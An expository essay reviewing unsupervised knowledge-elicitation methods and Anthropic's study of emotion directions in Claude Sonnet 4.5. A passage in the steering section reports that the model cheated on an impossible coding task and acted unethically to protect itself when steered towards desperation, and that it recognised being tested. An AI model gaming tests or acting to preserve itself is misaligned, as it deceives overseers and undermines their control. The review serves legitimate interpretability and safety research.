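In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used logic in place of labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and the researchers expected few other features of a model's activity to follow this rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in that activity that follows it.

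The researcher answers each question in a set of yes/no questions both ways, which gives one text ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). The researcher then records the model's activity as it processes each text. The most obvious difference within each pair is the last word, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove the effect of this difference, the researcher subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from the activity for each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This step is called normalisation.

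A probe then turns the activity for each text into a number p between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term rewards confidence and is zero only if one of the probabilities is 0. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

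To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so the loss doesn't determine whether a result above 0.5 means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues scored both versions and kept the better one, which uses a small amount of information from the labels. They also describe a way to avoid this in principle.

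Across ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose slightly. This suggests that the method can recover correct answers even when the model's outputs are wrong. It is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the extra text may have confused them.

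### Why any yes/no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Let h(q) be any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. Take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss is then

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

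The second term, min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², is also 0, because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) must be 0. So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is just h(q).

For example, h(q) could be 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 if it begins with "Are". The table compares a probe for this feature with a perfect probe for truth. Each pair of numbers gives p(x⁺) and p(x⁻).

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe | "Is" probe | Loss of each probe |
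|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is the Moon a star? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The "Is" probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, and its loss is as good as the truth probe's. There are 16 ways to divide four questions between "yes" and "no", and each has a probe with zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes. Whatever loss a probe has, some other probe has exactly the same loss and gives any set of answers one cares to choose. (This version uses a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

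The proofs show that these probes exist, not that training will find them. A simple probe can only use features that the model's activity already varies with. The probe must give opposite answers to the two texts in a pair, so it could match the "Is" column only if the activity varied with a combination of the question's first word and the text's last word. The theorem therefore removes the logical argument for expecting the method to find truth, but it doesn't establish what the method finds in a real model.

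### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews. In each pair of texts, one described a review as positive and the other described the same review as negative. The "true" text was the one that fitted the review. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, contrast-consistent search and two simpler label-free methods did no better than chance at judging the reviews. Many runs of contrast-consistent search instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

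In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still judged the reviews well, so the sentiment information was still present but less prominent. Even calling the direction "Alice's opinion" is an interpretation, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it may only have recorded whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

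*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why the method picks out prominent features. The term that rewards confidence pushes the probe towards directions along which the activity varies a lot. On five datasets where the method normally worked well, probes trained on this term alone had average accuracies of 81–100%, while probes trained only on the term about negation reached 60–70%. The logical property of truth that inspired the method therefore contributed little to its accuracy. The method succeeded mostly because the pairs had been written so that truth was the main difference within each pair.

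*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial fix. The method averages the activity for the two texts in each pair, which should cancel out the effects of both the last word and the truth. It then clusters these averages, which should put the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another, and normalises each cluster separately. This subtracts the effect of the added word before the probe can learn it.

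In the model Mistral-7B, this repair raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% with random added words, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% and 85%. The repair did not fix a subtler sensitivity to the prompt. With or without it, accuracy on a set of tricky claims was 76% when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith who avoided common myths, compared with about 65% for a plain prompt. If the probe were reading a single fixed store of knowledge, mentioning the professor shouldn't change its accuracy. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion usually interfered less than in the original study, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

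### Labels that predict one another

These experiments used models that are now very old. A newer method, internal coherence maximisation, doesn't use a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a model a set of claims and search for the true/false labels that make most sense together, according to the model. They score a set of labels like this:

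U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label after seeing all the other claims with their labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true", and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the part that counts contradictions, the search can end up giving every claim the same label, which is very predictable but useless.

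Trying every combination would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and changes one at a time. It picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if U rises, and sometimes if U falls, though less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels.

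This deals with most of the arbitrary features in the 2023 proof, because if the labels follow a random division of the claims, the model can't predict one label from the rest and the score is low. Describing the task in words also helps determine which side is true and which is false. For example, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" could both be true or both be false without contradiction, but what the model has learned about the word "harmless" makes "true" the more likely label for both.

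The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 models. The last column shows how the same models did when the researchers trained or prompted them with each dataset's own labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
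| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method recovered something human labellers couldn't have taught. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using labels from their method in place of human preferences. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

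Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat the method, based on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. The rule is coherent, and a model could presumably learn it from enough examples. But nothing in the task pointed to that rule, and the model already had better-established concepts of what makes a good poem. They conclude that their method can only bring out concepts that are already "salient", or prominent, in the model.

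In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. One is bootstrapping, in which a researcher puts a model's own answers into the prompt as examples, collects new answers and repeats. Bootstrapping with a check for contradictions closed 83–100% of the performance gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with many correctly labelled ones. Even examples with random labels closed 53–93% of it, presumably because they show the model what kind of task it is doing. The datasets were therefore a fairly easy test of whether a method can find the right concept.

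They also found that correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA result. The check for contradictions required two answers to a question to have the same label whenever their correct labels were the same. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Logically, one of these could be right, but the check forced all four to share a label, so a model that could rule out London would also label the other three wrong. The 90.9% result therefore relied partly on correct labels, although the maths and helpfulness tasks had no such leak.

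When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. Without correct labels, a user couldn't have known when to stop.

### Three stress tests

Some of the same researchers then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets make the problem too easy because truth is their most prominent feature, they contain about as many true claims as false ones, and every claim has a definite answer. They removed these advantages one at a time and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models, including contrast-consistent search and bootstrapping (a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute). They also tested a probe trained with labels on an easy task,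 comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks.

Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation in one of the solutions changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that more prominent distractions lower accuracy more.

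The next dataset consists of real political statements, with no added distraction. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method gave answers that matched whether the statement was left-wing or right-wing better than whether it was true. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched how toxic the comments were at least as well as how explicit they were. Naming the intended concept in the prompt was usually not enough to make a method find it.

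**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for malicious computer commands will usually have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method gave a safe sequence of commands a better score than a malicious one. Guessing would get 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect method would get 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 in the larger model but 0.67 in the smaller one. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it never used the unbalanced data.

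Normalisation is one reason to expect trouble here. If every claim in the training set is correct, every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false, so subtracting the effect of the last word should also subtract truth. Contrast-consistent search did get much worse with maths solutions that were all correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, it did as well as with balanced data, or better, which this explanation can't account for.

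**Unanswerable questions.** The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a basic part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

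where maths and opinions count equally in the second variance. The result is close to 100% if the opinions all get the same middling score, and 50% if they get the same spread of scores as the maths. Every label-free method was below 60%, as was the probe trained on comparing numbers. In a blog post on the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they explain that some methods had learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapping ended up labelling all the liberal opinions correct.

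They tried two remedies. One combined the label-free loss with labels from the easy task, hoping that the labels would rule out irrelevant concepts. The other combined the answers of up to 256 different probes, in case truth was a prominent feature but not the most prominent one. Each remedy helped in some cases. For instance, some combinations of probes avoided tracking political leaning, but they failed on the online comments. Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference to the problem of the agreeing professor. No method did well on all three tests.

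Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and they didn't test the largest models or methods that retrain the whole model. But their tests favoured the unsupervised probes in one way, by using the correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". The researchers could see the failures only because they had the answers. Someone using such a method on questions that nobody can answer would get confident results whether or not the method had found truth.

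### Why the data fit many concepts

Philosophers described this problem long before language models existed. Quine's "gavagai", which could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", is one example. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a related point. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence equally supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green". But emeralds first examined after that date would be blue under the first claim and green under the second.

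A tester could eventually detect that a model had learned "grue" by trying new cases, just as showing the smile detector enough people who smile without being happy would reveal its mistake. But no new rabbit will ever separate Quine's meanings. New cases can separate truth from "what people believe", but only if they are questions that people get wrong, and the tester has the wrong answers to those. Farquhar and colleagues think language models probably represent the beliefs of many groups and characters, because this helps to predict what those groups and characters will write. Each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the loss may not rule them out.

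A theorem that Francesco Locatello and colleagues published in 2019 gives a similar result for learning separate factors, such as the age and expression of a face, from unlabelled data. They proved that, without further assumptions, the data can't determine which factors produced them. Suppose pictures depend on two independent factors, a and b, which both follow a standard bell curve. We can define two new factors:

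u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Like a and b, u and v are independent and follow a standard bell curve, and a and b can be calculated from them. So u and v could produce exactly the same collection of pictures, even though each of them mixes age with expression. No number of pictures is enough to determine which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to other distributions, with infinitely many such mixed alternatives in each case.

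People and machines do learn useful concepts, so they must be relying on something besides the data. Separate factors can be recovered if the data are a weighted sum of independent factors, at most one of which follows a bell curve. Their order, direction and scale remain unknown, so someone still has to say which factor is happiness and which end of it means happy. Contrast-consistent search relies on the assumption that truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs.

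Internal coherence maximisation relies on what the model has already learned. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) treat the trained model as a prior, meaning an assignment of probabilities to every possible set of answers before anyone looks at the labels. Their theory balances how well a set of answers fits N known labels against a penalty of roughly

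√(−log₂(prior probability) / N)

With 10,000 labels, a set of answers with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one with a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ gets about 0.2, so the second would have to fit the labels 10 percentage points better to be chosen. With no labels, the choice depends only on the prior. Qiu and colleagues show that choosing this way works when the prior is close to the process that produces the correct answers. A model trained on human writing may well meet this condition for school maths, but its prior may favour the popular mistake on questions where most people are wrong.

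A few labels can remove a lot of the ambiguity. Suppose a tester has narrowed the candidates down to truth and 1,000 other concepts, each of which agrees with truth on half of all questions. Each labelled question rules out about half of the remaining wrong concepts, so after 20 questions the chance that any of them remains is about one in a thousand. These labels would easily separate truth from political leaning or a planted word, but not from human belief, because people supply the labels. This is less of a problem for the human concept of fear, because people are the authority on what they mean by the word, even though they can be wrong about whether a stranger is afraid.

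## Finding emotion concepts inside a language model

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can start from the word people use for it instead of searching without labels. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this in April 2026 with the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. To learn why the model sometimes writes as if it were pleased or worried, they looked for a direction in its internal activity for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

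### How the researchers found the directions

For each emotion, the researchers had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. This produced about 205,000 stories across all the emotions. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said, thought and felt in their bodies. In one "nervous" story, a player waits outside the coach's office, wiping sweaty palms on his jeans.

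The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through. For each story, they averaged the activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They calculated each direction like this:

direction for an emotion = average activity over its stories − average activity over all the emotions

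Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the subtraction should cancel the effect of fences and neighbours, along with anything common to all short stories.

The directions still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded the model's activity on dialogues with no emotional content and found the principal components, the lines along which this activity varied most. They took enough components to cover half the variation and removed the part of each emotion direction that lay along them. For example, if a direction were (3, 4) and the neutral activity varied only along the first coordinate, they would keep (0, 4). Their main findings held with or without this step.

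The model had learned without emotion labels, but the researchers needed labelled examples to locate the directions. The model wrote those examples itself, so the method could be circular. If Claude had an odd idea of smugness, its "smug" stories would contain the same odd idea, and the resulting direction would fit them perfectly. The researchers read only 300 of the 205,000 stories, ten for each of 30 emotions. The stories therefore can't establish that the model's concepts match people's, and most of the evidence has to come from other text.

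### Recognising emotions that nobody names

The researchers ran the model on a large collection of documents and chat conversations, and found that the passages where each direction was most active fitted its emotion. They also wrote 12 messages that each implied an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps (happy). In another, the user forgot their mother's birthday and was at a party instead (guilty). Just before the model replied, the direction for the intended emotion was usually strongly active. All 12 messages also activated the "loving" direction, which the researchers link to the model's tendency to give caring replies.

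Twelve messages is a very small sample, and the researchers themselves decided which emotion each one implied. A person whose phone is dying while someone breaks into their flat might be desperate as well as afraid. The researchers could have asked a group of people to rate the messages, then compared the model with those ratings instead of with their own expectations.

A cleverer check changed only a number in the user's message. The user says they have just taken a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller, for back pain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. In another version, the user says they feel great, their pain is gone and they would like more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg made the "terrified" direction more active, mostly in later layers, even though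 the user was cheerful. Emotional vocabulary can't easily explain this, since the two messages differ by a single digit.

The model also handled negation. In early layers, the direction for an emotion was about equally active at the emotion word whether users wrote that they were feeling the emotion or that they were not. By the late layers, its activity had fallen almost to zero when users wrote that they were not feeling it. A method that only counted emotional words would have treated the two sentences much the same.

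Examples involving doses and negations are very different from the stories used to produce the directions, so this is good evidence that the directions work on new kinds of cases. Error rates would make the evidence stronger. The researchers mostly present examples they designed themselves, so it is hard to tell how often a direction would respond to the wrong thing in ordinary use.

### Whose emotion it is

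When a user is upset, a model may represent the user's distress, its own sympathetic reply, or both. The researchers separated these using eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone. In one, the user has sharp chest pains but is sure they are nothing to worry about. Across these messages, activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only .11 with activity just before the reply. Activity just before the reply had a correlation of .87 with the reply's emotional content.

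The model could also keep track of two people's emotions in the same passage. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. In a scenario with a calm friend, the direction for calm became active again when the later sentence referred back to that friend with a word like "her".

They then generated conversations between two speakers with randomly chosen emotions, and calculated one set of directions for the emotions of the person speaking and another for those of the other person. For a given emotion, the two directions were almost unrelated. But the emotions were arranged the same way within each set, with fear close to anxiety, for example. The results were the same whether the speakers were a human and an AI assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2".

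A person uses the same concept for their own fear and for someone else's, but the model has separate sets of directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other person's. The original directions, which came from the stories, are much closer to the current speaker's set, so a tester who relied on them to find the model's concept of fear could miss its representation of a frightened listener. The directions for the other person also seem to include a reaction to that person's emotion. When the researchers steered the model with "the other speaker is afraid" after the greeting "Hi, Claude", it replied that the user was safe. The direction for an angry listener was closest to the directions for the speaker's own "sorry" and "guilty".

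### The search for a lasting emotional state

The story-based directions mostly track whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words, so they can switch to a fictional character's emotion and back again. By contrast, someone who has just had terrible news will still be sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers therefore tried to find a representation that tracks a character's emotion continuously, even when it doesn't show.

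They generated scenes that began by describing a character's emotion. The character then expressed it, hid it, or did something unrelated to it. A probe had to identify the emotion from the model's activity during the character's own words, choosing from 15 emotions. On scenes that the researchers had kept out of training, it did very well:

| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
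| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Tells a story about a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 83% |
| Guessing | 7% |

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the probe for hidden feelings on ordinary documents, and it failed. Even its strongest responses were very weak, and they came from passages with little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated scenes. It may also have picked up the opening description, because a language model can use earlier text while processing later text. In that case, the probe was detecting the description of the character rather than a continuing state.

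Testing on the held-out scenes couldn't reveal the problem because the researchers had generated them with the same instructions as the training scenes. Both sets would have had the same quirks, just as a second batch of wolf photographs might also have snow in the background.

The researchers also looked for directions that represent concealed emotions, using conversations where somebody felt one thing and showed another. In other text, the "anger" direction they found was active when people said things like "I am not angry" or "it's okay". They also steered the model while it wrote the reply of a man threatened with death over a debt. The man admitted that he was afraid when the model wasn't steered, but denied being afraid of anything when it was steered with the concealed-fear direction. The researchers concluded that these directions represent the "deflection" of an emotion, where the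 context implies it but the person doesn't express it, rather than the privately felt emotion.

The failure doesn't prove that the model has no lasting emotional states. A state might not lie along a single direction, or the model might recall it from earlier text only when needed. But the failure is a reason to be cautious about newer uses of emotion probes. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports that such probes measured more joy and less fear in a later model, Mythos 5, when the interviewer claimed to be from Anthropic's model welfare team. If the probes mostly track the reply the model is about to write, this difference may reflect how the model answers such an interviewer more than any stable mood.

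### How the emotions are arranged

The researchers compared the 171 directions. Fear was close to anxiety, joy was close to excitement, and joy and sadness pointed in roughly opposite directions. They then calculated the principal components of the set. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 words that also appeared in a study of human ratings, it had a correlation of .81 with valence. The second accounted for 15% of the variation and had a correlation of .66 with arousal. The two components roughly reproduce the circumplex, the circle in which psychologists often arrange emotions.

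The percentages depend partly on the word list. It includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified" and "panicked", and each near-synonym gives its part of the space more weight. Adding twenty more words for contentment would change the components even though the model stayed the same. The two components also leave 59% of the variation unexplained, and some of that presumably separates fear from anger, which valence and arousal distinguish poorly.

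When the researchers sorted the directions into ten clusters, most of the clusters looked sensible. "Furious", "resentful" and "irritated" went together, as did "calm", "serene" and "relaxed". But the largest cluster put "amazed" and "awestruck" with "terrified" and "disgusted", and another put "nostalgic" and "infatuated" with "worthless" and "grief-stricken". Few people would group them that way. However, the algorithm has to put every word in exactly one of ten clusters, so an unexpected grouping isn't strong evidence that the model's concept differs from people's.

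Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the human-like arrangement particularly surprising. They expected that a simple embeddings model, given the same stories or even just the emotion words, might produce something similar, and they treated the result as a "sanity check". They are right to be modest, because any system that had learned which words people use in similar contexts should do fairly well on this test. We can therefore conclude little from a good result about whether the model has more than word associations, although a bad result would have been alarming.

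### What steering changed

The strongest part of the study tests how the directions affect the model's behavior. In a simple experiment, the researchers added each direction to the model's activity as it completed the sentence "He feels", which made the matching emotion word more likely. A direction that represented only the word would have the same effect, so they also tested whether adding a direction could change the model's choices.

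Researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from appealing to criminal, and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair. They used its answers to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used to rank chess players from their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Before any steering, activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of .71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to have lower ones (−.74).

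They then steered the model only while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been preferred to an alternative half the time would now be preferred about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". They tested 35 directions in all. The more closely a direction had tracked the model's preferences beforehand, the more steering with it changed them in the expected way (a correlation of .85). Merely disrupting the model wouldn't have produced this pattern.

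However, the steering was strong, adding a change half as large as the model's typical internal activity, and this may have changed how the model understood the activities. The researchers checked by asking it to describe them under steering. At a strength of 0.3, "blissful" led it to call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misunderstanding the activity rather than liking it more.

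The preference results are also stronger evidence about pleasantness than about particular emotions. Directions for pleasant emotions generally went with higher preference, and Claude's ratings of each emotion's valence correlated at .76 with how closely that emotion's direction tracked preference. A model with only a single scale from good to bad might have produced much of the same pattern.

Tests of misconduct provide better evidence of distinct emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues put the model in situations where it could cheat on an impossible programming task or act unethically to protect itself. Steering towards "desperate" made misconduct much more common, and steering towards "calm" made it much rarer. In one of these tests, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced misconduct, so valence alone can't explain the effects. That test used an early version of the model because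 the released version too often recognised that it was being tested.

When steered towards "desperate", the model cheated on one programming task while its written reasoning stayed composed. A direction that only made desperate-sounding words more likely should have made the model's language more desperate without giving the model any particular reason to cheat. This is the study's best evidence that a direction can play something like the causal role of an emotion concept.

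### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the "desperate" direction might instead track a kind of situation, such as having few options left under pressure. People tend to describe such situations in emotional language, so a search based on emotion words would find the direction even if the model wasn't representing emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, saying that their directions may partly reflect "particular details of the settings used to elicit an emotion".

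Every emotion was paired with every topic, so the topic alone can't account for the directions. In one "happy" story, an inventor learns that somebody else has already patented his device, and he is relieved that he no longer has to risk the family's savings. But the model was free to add details that suited the emotion. In a "desperate" story about a childhood friend who doesn't remember someone, the character has also lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested. Such details could still link the "desperate" direction strongly to hopeless situations.

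Peiris finds it suspicious that steering with the "desperate" direction made the model cheat while appearing calm, since real desperation should show. This argument isn't very convincing, because desperate people often try to look composed. Peiris also discusses a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions became active as it presented an incorrect proof. A person who wrongly believed they had finished a proof would also be satisfied.

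The later preference data are more of a problem, because they raise the possibility that the link between positive emotions and preference could be less general than the April study suggests. In Sonnet 4.5, preference correlated with pleasant emotions and, to some extent, with low arousal. According to Peiris, Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview and other models found that activity on preferred tasks correlated with high arousal (.35 to .43) but not consistently with pleasantness (−.14 to .22). The two sets of tasks may not be comparable, however.

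If appraisal theory is right, emotions and situations are not sharply distinct. Part of having the concept of desperation is knowing that it tends to arise when something important is at stake and the options are running out. To tell whether the "desperate" direction tracks desperation or only a lack of options, we can test it where the options run out but nothing is at stake, as when a player has only one legal move left in a casual game. If the direction were just as active there, it would be tracking the lack of options.

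### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of a person with an emotion, which the model produces using its internal representations of emotion concepts. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to one of its characters. Representing desperation helps the model predict how a desperate character will act, and it can use the same representation when the character is Claude. The link between the directions and preferences was also present in the base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, which suggests that the model learned most of this from human writing.

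The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. They note that it has no body, that the same directions represent emotions for Claude, the user and fictional characters, and that they found no lasting emotional state. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to saying that a laptop has "memory", which nobody takes to mean that it experiences remembering. She thinks a different word would cause less confusion, but admits that good ones are hard to find.

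In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even the functional claim goes too far. They say emotions help people interpret situations and also reorganise how people think. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions about threats. They accept that the model does some of the interpreting, but say it does none of the reorganising, because each step of its computation has a fixed structure. That doesn't quite follow, because how much weight the model gives to each earlier word depends on its current activity. A "fear" direction could therefore in principle narrow what the model attends to, though the study doesn't report a test of this.

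Goldenberg and Gross also object that the model has one consistent direction for each emotion, whereas brain activity varies a great deal between cases of the same emotion. But each direction is an average over 1,200 stories and, like Barrett's average American family, needn't match any single case. So the direction for fear can't show that the model represents every case of fear in the same way.

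This dispute matters less than it might seem for testing whether a model has learned human emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that the model has learned to represent these concepts, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise says that the evidence concerns concepts, not complete emotions. A person can understand grief without grieving, and a model could have the human concept of fear without ever being afraid.

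### Scoring the study on the five tests

| Test of sameness | Score | Evidence that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts on cases | Good | Ratings of the same messages by a large group of people |
| Same verdicts on new kinds of case | Good for the emotion of the moment, poor for lasting states | Error rates on many cases that the researchers didn't design |
| Same similarities | Good, but the test is easy | A closer match to people than word associations can produce |
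| Same causal role | Fairly good | Similar effects from weaker steering, and cases that separate an emotion from its usual situation |
| Same reference | Untested | Agreement about what gives a direction its reference |

The scores apply to one model and mainly to the dozen or so emotions that the researchers examined closely. They checked "afraid" and "desperate" in several ways, but examined most of the 171 directions, such as "valiant" and "droopy", far less closely. Causal evidence also has limits. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of emotion directions in two small open models and cautioned that such effects don't show that the mechanism is unique to emotion.

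The study wasn't designed to test reference. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words inherit their reference from human writers. If so, the "afraid" direction might inherit a reference too, because it makes words like "panic" and "terror" more likely. But it would still make those words more likely even if it responded to the wrong situations.

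## Ruling out word associations and artefacts of the method

Sofroniew and colleagues could tell from Claude's internal activity which emotion a story was about. This doesn't establish that Claude has concepts of those emotions, because the words in a story may be enough to identify its emotion. Stories about frightened people tend to mention footsteps, locked doors and racing hearts, and these words also tend to occur near "afraid" in ordinary writing. The stories could be sorted using a good enough record of which words occur together, without any understanding of what happens in them.

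### How far word associations go

Elan Barenholtz tried this with static word embeddings in *World Properties without World Models*. Sofroniew and colleagues hadn't released their stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions that a small open model had written to the same instructions. Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of all the words in each story, calculated a direction for each emotion much as the original study had, and tested the directions on new topics.

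If w₁ to wₙ are the embeddings of a story's words and d is the direction for an emotion, the story's score is

d · (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n = (d · w₁ + … + d · wₙ)/n

Each word therefore contributes a fixed amount, whatever the words around it. "He was calm but she was terrified" gets the same score as "she was calm but he was terrified".

Even so, the method worked quite well. Given a story about one emotion and a story about another, it scored the first higher for its emotion 84–88% of the time on average, depending on the embeddings. (This is the area under the curve, or AUC, and guessing gives 50%.) Choosing among all 12 emotions, it was right for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 8% for guessing uniformly. Directions that Barenholtz built from the emotion words alone were right 28–33% of the time.

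The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, but not other words associated with the emotion. People can guess that a man is desperate from reading that he has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested, and a table of word associations could be used to make the same guess. Barenholtz also tested human-written Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels. Removing every comment that contained any of 244 emotion words, about a quarter of the total, lowered the AUC by only about one percentage point, from 79–82% to 78–81%.

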